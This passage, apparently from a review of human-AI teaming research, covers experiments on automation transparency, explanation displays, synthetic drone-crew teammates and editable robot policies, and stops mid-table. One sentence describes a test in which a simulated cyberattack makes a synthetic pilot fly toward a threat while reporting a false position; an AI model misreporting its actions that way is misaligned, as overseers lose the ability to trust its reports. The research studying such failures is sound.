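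An experiment by Skraaning and Jamieson came closer to testing high delegation. They gave nuclear operators a program that ran a cold start-up of the whole plant, and showed detailed information about its activities on separate displays. The operators' awareness and workload did not change, but they became worse at detecting deviations and verifying information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not follow the plant and the program at the same time, and that the extra screens drew their attention away. The experiment changed both the type of automation and the position of the information, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

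This suggests that an explanation has to be attached to something the person can still decide. A mail agent that asks before deleting can show its reasons beside the button. If it deletes every night without asking, the same reasons in a log will probably go unread. The owner could use them when first setting the agent's limits, or when the agent stops to ask about a kind of message it has not handled before. Transparency can improve an approval request, but these experiments give little reason to think it can replace one.

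### What student operators tell us about laypeople

Twelve of the 17 experiments used participants who were not experts in the subject. Most of these participants were university students or local people who took part for money or course credit. Four experiments used people the review counts as experts, but in two of them these were car drivers. The remaining experiment did not describe its participants.

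The use of student participants in these experiments is partly an advantage for learning what laypeople need. The results show that people without professional experience can use reasons and forecasts to judge a machine's proposal, sometimes with no measurable increase in effort. Reviewers usually criticize the use of students because they are poor substitutes for military operators.

But the researchers also gave participants much of the knowledge a layperson lacks. Mercado's students knew nothing about how the software worked, but they had learned enough about the task to check its plans. They knew which factors made a plan good, received the relevant intelligence, and had a definite right answer to find. A person who asks an agent to choose a pension has no such briefing, so they may understand every reason the agent displays and still not know that it left out the exit fee.

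Displays can also be hard to read without practice. Chen and colleagues discuss an icon that combines five kinds of evidence about trustworthiness. They warn that it has a steep learning curve because there are too many possible combinations to recall quickly, and that two versions may differ in only one small detail, which makes them easy to confuse. Operators can learn the icon in training, but someone who has just installed an agent can't be expected to know what details such as a half-transparent wedge mean.

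The experiments had between 10 and 176 participants, so some were too small to provide strong evidence. They also don't show what happens after months of use, when the owner has pressed "Approve" several hundred times and nothing has gone wrong.

### Two attempts to calculate the overall effect

Van de Merwe and colleagues did not calculate an average effect, because many of the experiments reported too few statistics. Two statistical reviews tried to calculate one and seem to disagree. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) drew on many studies and concluded that transparency has benefits. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023), a talk based on a doctoral dissertation, found little evidence that transparency is a principle designers can apply generally.

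Sargent's and Rajabiyazdi's analyses combined different things. Rajabiyazdi counts 81 studies in Sargent's analysis and objects that it specifies no basis for comparing them. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, and grouped them by how many types of information the display added. As a result, one of its analyses pooled only ten studies. Rajabiyazdi writes that this analysis did not support the conclusion that transparency improves performance on average in studies like these.

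That result does not establish that the displays have no effect. The analysis expressed each result as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. It used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from study to study around an average μ, with variance τ². With ten studies, the estimate of μ can be so uncertain that zero remains possible, even if some of the displays worked very well.

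A designer usually wants to know something else, namely what will happen with a new display. The range for that, called a prediction interval, is approximately

μ̂ ± t√(τ² + SE²),

where μ̂ is the estimated average, SE is its standard error and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies. More studies shrink SE, but they don't remove τ², the real variation between displays. So Sargent's team could be right that transparency helps on average while Rajabiyazdi is right that nobody can count on it in the next system.

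Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with help from a machine-learning program. The program showed its rationale as a graph of how much each measurement counted, as decision rules, or as both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that showing a rationale improved performance, reliance, trust or workload. The students knew some engineering, so a lack of background doesn't easily explain the result.

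At the time of the talk, Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies in the meta-analysis or the risk of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Publication bias would normally make transparency look better than it is, both in this meta-analysis and in Sargent's analysis.

### Do explanations help people check, or just persuade them?

An explanation can also make bad advice more convincing. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants recruited online judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants gave them recommendations, with explanations in some conditions.

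People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. They made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Chen and colleagues' two measures would show this as a rise in correct acceptance and a fall in correct rejection. If the experimenters had measured only how often people agreed with good advice, the explanations would have appeared to help.

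Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) reply in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that such failures are not inevitable. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, L is the loss from accepting wrong advice and c is the cost of checking. An explanation that takes as long to verify as the original problem leaves c where it was. The person then has little reason to read it closely, and may take its mere presence as a sign of competence.

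In five studies, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard, explanations that made a wrong answer easy to spot reduced over-reliance. When the maze was easy, people could check the answer without help, and explanations made little difference. Explanations that were harder to follow worked less well, and people relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

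This account fits Bansal's results fairly well. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a review positive shows the basis for its answer, but participants still have to read the review to know whether the answer is right. The account also fits Mercado's results, where the display listed the factors behind a plan and the students could compare them with messages they had just read. However, a maze is an unusually favourable case because anyone can see that a path runs into a wall, and errors in most decisions about money or medicine are harder to see.

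The inequality also implies that if a mail agent is wrong only once in ten thousand deletions, p is so small that the owner may reasonably stop checking, however good the explanation is. On this view, Endsley's conundrum can arise even when operators aren't lazy. Designers can still make checking take very little effort, or ask for it only where L is large, such as before deleting a tax record but not a newsletter.

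In a more recent experiment, *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants accepted or rejected advice about uninhabited vehicles. Greater display transparency improved their accuracy, decision time and perceived workload. When their trust was inappropriate, some participants also received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully, but this did not improve accuracy. Vasconcelos's team would probably have predicted this, because telling people to be careful does not make checking easier.

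Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that transparency made people more accurate, but operators who could choose their own level of transparency did no better than those given a fixed one. A "Why?" button may keep a screen tidy, but this study gives no sign that it improves decisions. It also relies on the user to suspect that something needs explaining.

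The effort of checking a plan also varies between people. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that fuller information made people more accurate only if they had good attentional control, the ability to keep their attention on what matters. If everyone gets the same approval screen, the people who find it hardest to supervise an agent may also benefit least from its explanations. A shorter list of things to check might help them more than a fuller account of the agent's reasoning, but that would need to be tested separately.

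## A synthetic pilot on a three-member crew

The operators in those display experiments mostly worked alone and judged one plan at a time. On a crew, each member has facts that somebody else needs, and nobody sees the whole job. Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and Christopher Myers studied what happens when a computer program replaces one crew member. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, a report to the US Navy by Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), gives the fullest account. The main comparison is in a journal article, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, by McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018).

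The crew flies a simulated drone and photographs targets on the ground. Its members communicate only by text chat, and each has a separate job:

- The navigator plans the route. Only the navigator starts out knowing which waypoint comes next, whether it is a target, and what limits on speed and altitude apply there.
- The pilot controls heading, altitude and speed.
- The photographer operates the camera, and knows what altitude and speed a good picture requires and whether the last picture came out.

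Suppose the next target is called H-area. The navigator tells the pilot its name and speed limits. The photographer needs the aircraft above 3,000 feet and asks the pilot to climb. The pilot does so and, ideally, reports the new altitude. The photographer takes the picture and tells the other two that it is good. Without that message, the pilot may wait over a finished target or leave one that still needs a photograph.

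### Three kinds of pilot

Cooke and colleagues compared 30 three-member crews. The pilot was the program in ten crews, a novice recruited like the other two members in another ten, and one of the experimenters in the last ten. The experimenter knew the task well and followed a script for exchanging information with the others at the right time. The 70 participants were all students, with an average age of about 24. They were not drone operators, but the researchers taught them the task and how to write to the pilot. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes in a single seven-hour session.

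The synthetic pilot was built on ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thinking, and had a vocabulary of 58,000 words, but it was still easy to confuse. The written instructions warned participants that it would probably not recognise "haere" as H-area, because the misspelling is so close to "here". They also advised putting everything about a waypoint into one message. If the photographer's request for more altitude arrived halfway through the navigator's description of the next waypoint, the pilot might apply it to the wrong waypoint.

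| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score, out of 1,000 | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score, out of 1,000 | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target, out of 1,000 | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Quality of coordination, rated 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates offered | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The mission score starts at 1,000 and falls with missed targets, slow photography and time spent in a warning or alarm state. The type of pilot had a large effect on the score (F(2, 27) = 11.30, η² = 0.45). Crews with the experimenter as pilot scored significantly higher than crews with a synthetic or novice pilot, which did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.178). McNeese and colleagues conclude that crews with a synthetic pilot performed as well as ordinary human crews on whole missions but handled individual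 targets less efficiently.

"As well as" slightly overstates the result, because with ten crews of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. In four missions the program stopped responding, and the researchers filled in the missing scores with statistical estimates. Crews with the synthetic pilot also got worse between the first mission and the last, while those with the experimenter improved.

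In 120 test runs with simple software partners, the program had scored 889, well above the human average, but with people it scored 608. Malfunctions may explain part of the drop, but a buyer who had seen only the test runs would have expected a much better teammate.

### Offering facts and asking for them

The researchers say a crew member pushes information by offering it before anyone asks, as when a pilot writes "I am at 2,500 feet now," and pulls information by requesting it, as when a photographer writes "What is your altitude?"

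Crews with the experimenter offered the most status updates and crews with the synthetic pilot the fewest. In novice crews, questions about other members' status fell from 14.2 in the day's first mission to 7.4 in the last. In the experimenter's crews they fell from 17.9 to 12.7. Both declines were presumably because people had learned what the others needed. In crews with the synthetic pilot, the questions barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.8.

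Cooke and colleagues describe these last crews as pulling information more than they pushed it, which is hard to reconcile with 14.9 updates against fewer than six questions. A later summary by the same group, *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019), adds that the all-human crews did more of both. The crews with the program seem better described as quiet, since they exchanged less information and did not develop the habit of anticipating one another.

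According to the summary, this resulted from the pilot's design. The program could ask for what it needed for its own task, but it had very little understanding of what the navigator and photographer were doing, so it could not tell when they needed something from it. Its passivity then seems to have spread to the people. The researchers call this entrainment, meaning that one member changes how the rest of the crew communicates.

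They looked for entrainment in the rhythm of the chat. For every minute, they recorded which of the three members had sent a message, and then looked for stretches in which the same pattern came back. The measure, called determinism, is

DET = Σ l·P(l) for l ≥ l_min, divided by Σ l·P(l) for all l,

where l is the length of a repeated stretch, P(l) is how often stretches of that length occur, and l_min is the shortest stretch that counts as a sequence. A crew whose pattern repeats perfectly scores 100%. In three example crews, the one with the synthetic pilot scored 52%, the one with a novice 34% and the one with the experimenter 47%. The researchers suggest that good crews fall between rigid and erratic. This is an interesting idea, but minutes in which everyone was silent also count as repetition, and in an earlier experiment by the group the example of less predictable communication scored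 46%. The number probably has no fixed meaning from one experiment to the next.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of volunteering information, because the experimenter flew better than the novices and asked good questions too. Crews that volunteered more information tended to perform better, but crews that are doing well may also have more time to keep each other informed.

### Reading awareness from the messages

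The National Academies use Endsley's definition of team situation awareness, which is the degree to which every member has the awareness that their own responsibilities require. So if the pilot needs a fact, it is not enough for the navigator to know it.

*Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2019) defines team situation awareness as getting the right information from the right person in time to overcome an unexpected event. This let the researchers measure it from the crew's communication, without stopping the mission to question anyone. During each mission they introduced a "roadblock", such as an unplanned target. The navigator then had to fit the target into the route and give the pilot its details, and the pilot and photographer had to agree on an altitude. The researchers recorded who told whom what about the roadblock,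 and in what order. Crews with the synthetic pilot scored significantly lower on this measure than all-human crews.

They also recorded whether the crew overcame each roadblock. The odds of success were about four times as high with the experimenter as with a novice, and about seven times as high as with the synthetic pilot. The difference between the synthetic and novice pilots was not significant (p = 0.194). This yes-or-no score doesn't measure how quickly crews recovered. The nearest measure of speed is efficiency at the target, which loses a point for every second spent there and 200 points for a bad or missing photograph. Crews with the synthetic pilot had the lowest efficiency.

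A chat log is imperfect evidence of what people know. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of 51 publications, argues that the number of messages is not evidence of shared thinking. A message has to contain something relevant to the task, and someone has to use it to update the team's shared understanding. Demir's measure comes closer to this than a message count does, because it tracks whether particular facts reach particular people. In an earlier experiment by Demir's group, crews that sent more messages tended to score slightly lower (r = −0.34).

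### A reason on request comes too late

None of the pilots in these experiments explained their reasoning, so any conclusion about explanation is an inference, though a fairly strong one. When the aircraft is approaching H-area, the photographer needs to know its altitude, and the pilot's reason for choosing it hardly matters. If the pilot has just descended to meet a limit the photographer doesn't know about, even a perfect explanation of the decision is no help unless the photographer thinks to ask for it, and the photographer has nothing to prompt the question.

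Asking also takes time. In another of the group's experiments, in which 20 crews used either voice or text, a text message went unread for 10.5 seconds on average. At that rate, a question and its answer add about 21 seconds of delay, not counting typing time, while a volunteered fact adds half that.

Many assistants work only on request, and researchers sometimes build experiments that way. In *When robots reshape teams*, a search-and-rescue experiment, a human or robot navigator gave directions only when a teammate asked, "Navigator, do you have any suggestions?" Just when a commander on such a team knows least about the route, they have to realise that a suggestion would be useful.

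Volunteering information doesn't help if the recipient already has it. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai and Mirsky (2025) tested an agent that worked out its human teammate's goals and shared its conclusions, either unprompted or on demand. Compared with an agent that did neither, it did not significantly improve performance or overall satisfaction, although participants' comments suggested that working with it felt more like collaboration. People generally know their own goals, but they can't see the agent's side of the work, such as the altitude it has just changed.

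### How much was the language to blame?

An agent built on a current language model would have no trouble with "haere", so some of the crew results are surely out of date. The message templates and probably some of the malfunctions were due to the technology of the time.

But the group also ran an experiment in which the pilot was always a human participant writing ordinary English, so language was not the problem. Sixty people, mostly in their early twenties, worked in 20 crews, and half the crews believed the pilot was a program. These crews liked the pilot more and reported less workload by the end, and their mission scores were almost identical to the others' (256 and 259, p = 0.94). Yet they planned less and handled targets less efficiently, according to the group's 2019 summary.

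So the label alone may have changed how people worked together, but the evidence has problems. When the researchers asked afterwards, 90% of those told their pilot was synthetic said they had suspected it was human. Cooke and colleagues think the question itself gave some people the idea. The two accounts also differ on whether the comparison crews had seen their pilot beforehand, and seeing the pilot might have helped them cooperate.

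*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a more recent experiment, had a similar result. A human expert secretly controlled the "AI" member of each mixed team, yet these teams did worse than all-human ones, and the gap widened as the task got harder. A lack of skill can't easily explain this, though playing an AI may have limited how the expert could communicate.

A person stood in for the machine in these two studies, so they can't show how a language model would behave on a crew. They do suggest that fluent language is not enough. A language-model agent would still need to keep track of what each person is doing and recognise when something it knows has become important to one of them. This is a different skill from answering any question clearly, though a language model might well be better at it than the old pilot was.

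A synthetic teammate can also be mistaken or volunteer false information. In the group's third experiment, 40 students in 20 crews flew ten missions with an experimenter who imitated the synthetic pilot. Over time the crews offered more information, asked for less, and got better at coping when a display failed, but they got worse at coping when the pilot misunderstood something or failed to anticipate a need. They also did poorly in the last mission, when a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly to a known threat while reporting that it was somewhere else.

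### Designing the task around who needs what

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed coactive design, a method that addresses these needs before anyone builds the agent. The designer divides the job into subtasks and asks who can do each one and who could help. The designer then works out what each party must be able to observe about the others, predict about their next actions, and direct, meaning influence or stop. It makes sense to do this separately for each subtask because people and machines may depend on each other more in some than in others, according to *Situation awareness training as a prerequisite for handling complexity in Human-autonomy teaming*.

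Suppose Ana and Ben want a weekend in Lisbon and have an agent to arrange it.

| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can help | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on dates | Ana and Ben | The agent, by comparing calendars | The agent sees that Ben has requested leave but doesn't have it yet | Both know that the agent treats an empty day as free | Either can block a day |
| Book flights | The agent | Ana and Ben, by checking names and times | Both see that the fare is non-refundable | Both know when the agent will pay | Either can put the booking on hold |
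| Replace a cancelled flight | The agent, Ana or Ben | Ana, who has to be at work on Monday | Both see the airline's notice | Both know whether the agent will rebook without asking | Either can choose another flight |

The agent finds a cheap fare that expires at six o'clock, and Ana approves it. If she asks why the agent chose this flight, it can answer truthfully and clearly that it is the cheapest direct one. But Ben's manager hasn't approved his leave, and Ben doesn't know that anyone is about to pay. The first two rows of the table show the designer that Ben needs a way to mark his leave as unconfirmed, and that the agent has to tell him, before it pays, that the fare is non-refundable.

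The table can also cover cases where the agent is wrong about its own work. If the airline sends its confirmation directly to both travellers, they don't have to rely on the agent to tell them it booked the right weekend.

The method is harder to apply when nobody can list the subtasks in advance. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that when an agent's plans and priorities change as it works, agreeing once on a result isn't enough, and people and the agent have to keep their understanding aligned as the plan develops. If the agent decides halfway through that a train to Porto would be cheaper, it has created a subtask that the table doesn't cover. Ana may not object to Porto, but she and Ben both need to hear about the change before the agent buys the tickets.

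## A building robot that shows novices its decision rules

Ana and Ben can plan around their agent only if they can predict what it will do next. Showing people the rules a machine follows can help them predict it. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues tried this in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022, first presented in 2021), with a robot that helped people build a house in the video game Minecraft.

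The house had four levels and almost 90 pieces, which only the person could place. The robot chopped two types of wood, mined two types of stone, made tools and planks, and left its surplus in a shared chest. The person could gather materials too. They couldn't send the robot messages, but their screen also showed the game from the robot's point of view. To finish quickly, they had to avoid gathering materials the robot was already gathering.

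The robot chose its actions with a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The policy consisted of decision trees, in which each answer to a question leads to another question or to a result. The robot used one tree to infer what the person was doing, such as building or chopping wood. It used another to choose its next action, based partly on that inference. The researchers wrote the trees by hand, with five versions of the action tree for successive stages of the build.

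### Reading the next move from a tree

Each tree had four possible results. This invented one is the same size:

- Is the person building?
  - **Yes.** Does the chest hold fewer than five pieces of wood?
    - Yes: chop birch.
    - No: mine cobblestone.
  - **No.** Does the robot have a pickaxe?
    - Yes: mine andesite, another type of stone.
    - No: make a pickaxe.

Suppose a player, Dana, is laying planks, the chest holds six pieces of wood, and the robot is mining cobblestone. Dana takes four pieces from the chest and carries on building. She can see from the tree that the robot will chop birch next, so she doesn't need to fetch more wood herself. She can also work backwards from a result. If she wants andesite, she can see that she has to stop building for a while and make sure the robot has a pickaxe.

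A simpler display might show only "mine cobblestone", which would be true but wouldn't warn Dana that the robot was about to change jobs.

Even an exact tree can mislead her. If the robot wrongly infers that she is crafting, it will follow the other branch, and when the build reaches its next stage, a different tree applies.

### Did people understand the robot better?

In the first experiment, 48 people with an average age of about 22 watched three games of about ten minutes each. One game came with no explanation. Another showed a short status phrase giving the robot's current action and what it inferred about the person. The third showed the full trees with the active path highlighted. Every two minutes, participants answered multiple-choice questions on the three levels of situation awareness.

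| Level | Typical question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | How much wood is in the chest? | No significant difference |
| Understanding | Does the robot take into account whether the person is crafting? | Tree best, then phrase, then no explanation (χ²(2) = 34.2, p < 0.001) |
| Foreseeing | What will the robot do after its current action? | Tree better than no explanation (F(2, 94) = 4.01, p < 0.05) |

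All three displays differed significantly from one another at the level of understanding. The only significant difference the paper reports at the level of foreseeing is between the tree and no explanation.

Anyone who remembered the tree could answer the questions about understanding, because the tree lists the facts that the robot uses. The questions about the robot's next action are better evidence, because people had to apply the rules to a new situation. But the participants were only watching and had no house to build, so they could give the tree as much attention as they liked.

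### Who built faster, and with which display

In the second experiment, 30 people aged 18 to 23 built the house themselves, first alone and then three times with the robot. Each time they worked with the robot, they saw a different display, in random order. The researchers told them they would meet three different robots, but it was the same one throughout. Half of the participants saw only an explanation of the robot's actions, while the other half also saw what the robot inferred about them.

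The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster players "experts" and the 13 slower ones "novices". Everyone, including the novices, had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, passed a tutorial, and received instructions on how to read the displays. All were equally new to the robot, so the labels describe skill at the task, not knowledge of the robot.

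| Display | Slower players ("novices") | Faster players ("experts") |
|---|---|---|
| Status phrase | Finished sooner than with no explanation (p < 0.05) | Took longer with explanations than without (t(33) = 2.09, p < 0.05, both displays combined) |
| Full tree | No significant gain over no explanation, and slower than with the phrase (p < 0.05) | Same combined result |

The novices gained from the short phrase but lost that advantage with the full tree. Some later papers report that novices gained from explanations, and others that the tree overloaded them, but the results don't show that the tree left them worse off than having no explanation. Explanations measurably slowed down only the experts. The experts also took longer when the display included the robot's inferences about them (F(1, 15) = 5.27, p < 0.05), while including those inferences made no significant difference to the novices.

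"Overload" is an interpretation. Participants' scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the displays, although their answers to its questions were not very consistent with one another. The second experiment also didn't measure situation awareness, so novices may have understood the tree and found no use for it, or they may have stopped reading it.

The evidence for the split itself is also fairly weak. The researchers divided the players after seeing their times, and both groups were small. The paper doesn't state how many minutes anyone gained or lost.

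### Why one explanation helps some people and slows others

Reading an explanation takes time, and the game didn't pause for it. The phrase might take one second to read and save a slower player a 20-second trip for stone that the robot is already mining. The tree might take six seconds to read and save only the same trip, unless the player also uses it to plan ahead. A fast player may glance at the robot's screen, guess correctly what it is doing, and skip the trip without an explanation, so reading one would only waste time.

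Paleja and colleagues give a similar reason for their result. They had designed the robot to be helpful, so its behaviour probably matched what experts already expected. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

Unlike the software that advised Mercado's students, the robot never proposed a bad plan, so an explanation could help people coordinate with it but not catch mistakes. The Minecraft result is therefore a poor argument for withholding explanations from experienced people when the machine may be wrong.

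The way experts use optional explanations supports this. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, an experiment from 2021, experts rarely asked an agent for explanations, mainly because they were short of time. When the agent worked very fast, they felt they learned more by watching it than by reading its explanations. They asked most often when the agent's decision differed from their own first choice. That is a sensible time to ask, but laypeople often have no first choice to compare with the agent's.

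Reviews of other systems also find that more explanation is not always better. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reports that explanations sometimes increased mental effort or slowed people down, particularly when a system offered several types at once. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* finds that explanations work better when something specific triggers them, such as low confidence or a risky action. A mail agent could likewise show a short phrase for routine work and its full rules before deleting a kind of message it has never deleted.

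### The display people liked most

Participants rated the robot as more intelligent (p < 0.01), felt closer to it (p < 0.01), and saw it as a better teammate (p < 0.05) when it showed its tree than when it gave no explanation. Experts and novices gave similar ratings. According to the paper's discussion, all users also found the robot more trustworthy with the tree, but the results support this only for the half who saw no inferences about themselves (F(2, 28) = 3.55, p < 0.05).

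A company that chose its display from these ratings would therefore pick the tree, which made neither group faster. This could matter most for inexperienced users. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* found that students expected AI to affect their work more, and were more willing to use it, than experienced controllers. It also cites earlier research in which less experienced users were more easily swayed by how intelligent a system seemed.

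For this reason, researchers need to measure performance and preference separately. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares how types of explanation affect performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference in a simulator where the situation keeps changing.

*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* describes another spaceflight experiment, which suggests when a longer explanation is worthwhile. Participants diagnosed spacecraft faults with help from an AI agent that gave either basic or advanced explanations. Their performance, trust and confidence all fell when the diagnosis was uncertain, and advanced explanations improved performance most in those cases. The participants had to judge whether the agent was right, so they had more to gain from the details than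 someone who only wants to know who is fetching the stone.

### Letting people change the rules

People who can read a robot's rules may dislike them. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let people rewrite the rules in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*. Their experiment used Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup.

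The researchers first showed how badly a robot with hidden rules can work with a human partner. They played alongside a robot controlled by an existing neural network, a model whose behaviour depends on many learned numerical values. The human player put an ingredient on a counter for the robot to pick up, an efficient strategy that the robot hadn't learned. The robot then stood still for about 80% of the remaining time. The player couldn't find out what the robot needed them to do, or correct it.

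The experiment had 50 participants aged 18 to 32, most of them engineering students. They played four rounds in each of two kitchens, with one of five robots:

- **Editable tree:** between rounds, the participant could change the questions, the actions and their probabilities.
- **Self-adjusting tree:** the robot retrained for five minutes on recent play, then showed its updated tree.
- **Visible tree:** the participant could read the rules but not change them.
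- **Hidden tree:** the rules were the same as those of the visible tree, but the participant never saw them.
- **Neural network:** the participant saw no rules.

In the first kitchen, a barrier forced the players to pass things to each other. The neural network did significantly better there than all four tree robots, and no group improved significantly over the rounds.

In the second kitchen, players could work separately, but they earned more by combining ingredients. People who could edit the tree did significantly better than people who could only read it. Those who could only read it did not do measurably better than those who couldn't see it. The neural network did significantly better than every tree robot except the editable one. Scores improved over the rounds with both the editable tree (p < 0.01) and the self-adjusting tree (p < 0.01).

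So being able to change the policy helped more than seeing it, but only in one kitchen. Players may also have had too little to learn from seeing the tree. It had two possible results in the first kitchen and three in the second, so an attentive player could probably have worked out the rules by watching the robot. People who edited the tree could expand it to 16 results, which gave them a potentially more capable robot as well as more control.

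The experiment can't separate the effect of understanding the robot from the effect of controlling it, because everyone who could change the robot also saw its decision tree. A fair test might let some people give the robot instructions, such as "leave the onions on the counter", without showing them its rules.

The tree robots also started out much weaker than the neural network, scoring about 171 to its 295 or so in simulations of the second kitchen. A simple hand-written strategy of sharing ingredients scored 408, and none of the human teams came close. Editing may therefore have been useful mainly because the trees needed so much repair.

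Editing the decision tree was also harder for some people than for others. Participants who already knew about decision trees improved more in the second kitchen (p < 0.01). Ratings of the editing screen averaged 58 with a standard deviation of almost 28, so some people found it easy and others found it very poor. Paleja and colleagues suggest that ordinary language might suit people better than a diagram. Someone who has never seen a decision tree would find it easier to write "don't touch anything from my landlord" than to edit a diagram.

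### When no short tree is exact

The trees in these experiments were the robots' actual rules, but most neural networks can't be written out this way. A tree with at most d yes-or-no questions in a row has at most 2^d outcomes, so the Minecraft trees, with d = 2, had four. The cooking robot received 13 yes-or-no facts about the kitchen, which can occur in up to 2^13, or 8,192, combinations, and a neural network can respond differently to each. The input to a language model can be almost any text, so there is no fixed list of facts to ask about.

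Another difficulty is that the cooking trees often ended in probabilities, such as a 70% chance of fetching an onion and a 30% chance of fetching a dish. A person could read such a tree perfectly and still predict the wrong action. The researchers found that trees with only one action at each end performed worse in training. Language models usually involve chance too, so the same request can produce different actions.

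A designer can still give a simplified account of a complex system, but has to decide how much detail to leave out. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, treat this as a mathematical problem. They explain an agent's reward function, which scores how desirable each situation is for the agent, by grouping similar situations together. The best grouping maximizes

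I(Y; Z) − β·I(X; Z),

where X is the full set of details, Z is the simplified description and Y is the score. I(Y; Z) measures how much the description reveals about the score, and I(X; Z) measures how much detail it keeps. Increasing β puts more weight on simplicity. On a map, a low β might give a separate score for almost every square, while a high β might give only "the north is good and the south is bad".

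In the experiments, people reported a higher workload when descriptions were more complex, and had a poorer understanding of what the agent valued when descriptions were less accurate. Accuracy was also related to how well people understood the agent's behaviour in a navigation task, but not in a task with more complicated pictures, so a good summary can fail because of how it is displayed.

A system can also explain one decision at a time. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large comparison of explanation types, found that counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led the machine to act differently, helped more than confidence scores. Dana used the tree as a counterfactual explanation when she worked out how to get andesite. A mail agent might write, "I would have kept this message if you had opened it in the past year." A language model can make up such a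 sentence, but the developer can test it by marking the message as opened and running the agent again.

Language models can also write exact rules for another program to follow. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a language model writes a decision tree for the cooking game and revises it to improve the score. Like the Minecraft robot's policy, the tree has one part for inferring what the partner is doing and another for choosing an action. The system then converts the tree into code that controls the robot. If the conversion is correct, people can read the rules the robot follows, even though they can't interpret the language model that wrote them.

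This works in a kitchen because a program can easily check whether a pot is full. A mail agent's decision tree might include the question "Is this a contract?", which takes a language model to answer. The owner would know exactly what the agent does with contracts but not which messages it will classify as contracts.

The owner can find out part of this by predicting what the agent will do. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* tests explanations of a self-driving car by asking people to predict its actions before and after they read one, and to rate their confidence each time. A mail agent could similarly show the owner twenty messages before its first night and ask which ones it will delete. If the owner is confident that the agent will keep a signed lease, but the agent has marked it as rubbish, the owner can correct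 the rule before the lease is deleted.

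## A network-repair task that varied autonomy and explanation together

*Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024) varied both a machine's autonomy and its explanations. An experiment that varies only one of these can't show whether people need more explanation as they delegate more.

The 44 participants set up small computer networks in Packet Tracer, a teaching program from Cisco that simulates the equipment. Each participant worked as the physical technician, switching on devices and dragging cables between them. A teammate, the software technician, configured the devices by typing commands. Participants believed this teammate was an AI, but it was a researcher following a script in a chat window.

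The two jobs depended on each other, because the teammate could reach a device only after the participant had plugged a console cable into it. Suppose the participant has just connected a router. What happened next depended on the version of the teammate:

- **Autonomy.** At the low level, the teammate asked permission for every action and waited for the participant to agree. At the high level, it announced each action and went ahead.
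- **Explanation.** The brief version reported only when it started and finished a task. The full version also opened a window with the commands it had used and explained why it had used them.

Each person worked at one level of autonomy but received both kinds of explanation, in varying order. After each exercise, they rated statements about the teammate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

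Most participants were not complete laypeople. The researchers looked for people with a background in computing, and 37 of the 44 had at least some experience with IT or networking. Their average age was about 35. The exercises were for beginners, and everyone practised first, so participants knew something about the technology and the task but were new to this teammate.

### Fuller explanations, lower ratings

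| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Brief reports | Full explanation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1.96 | 1.77 | 0.04 |
| Competence | 1.84 | 1.67 | 0.02 |

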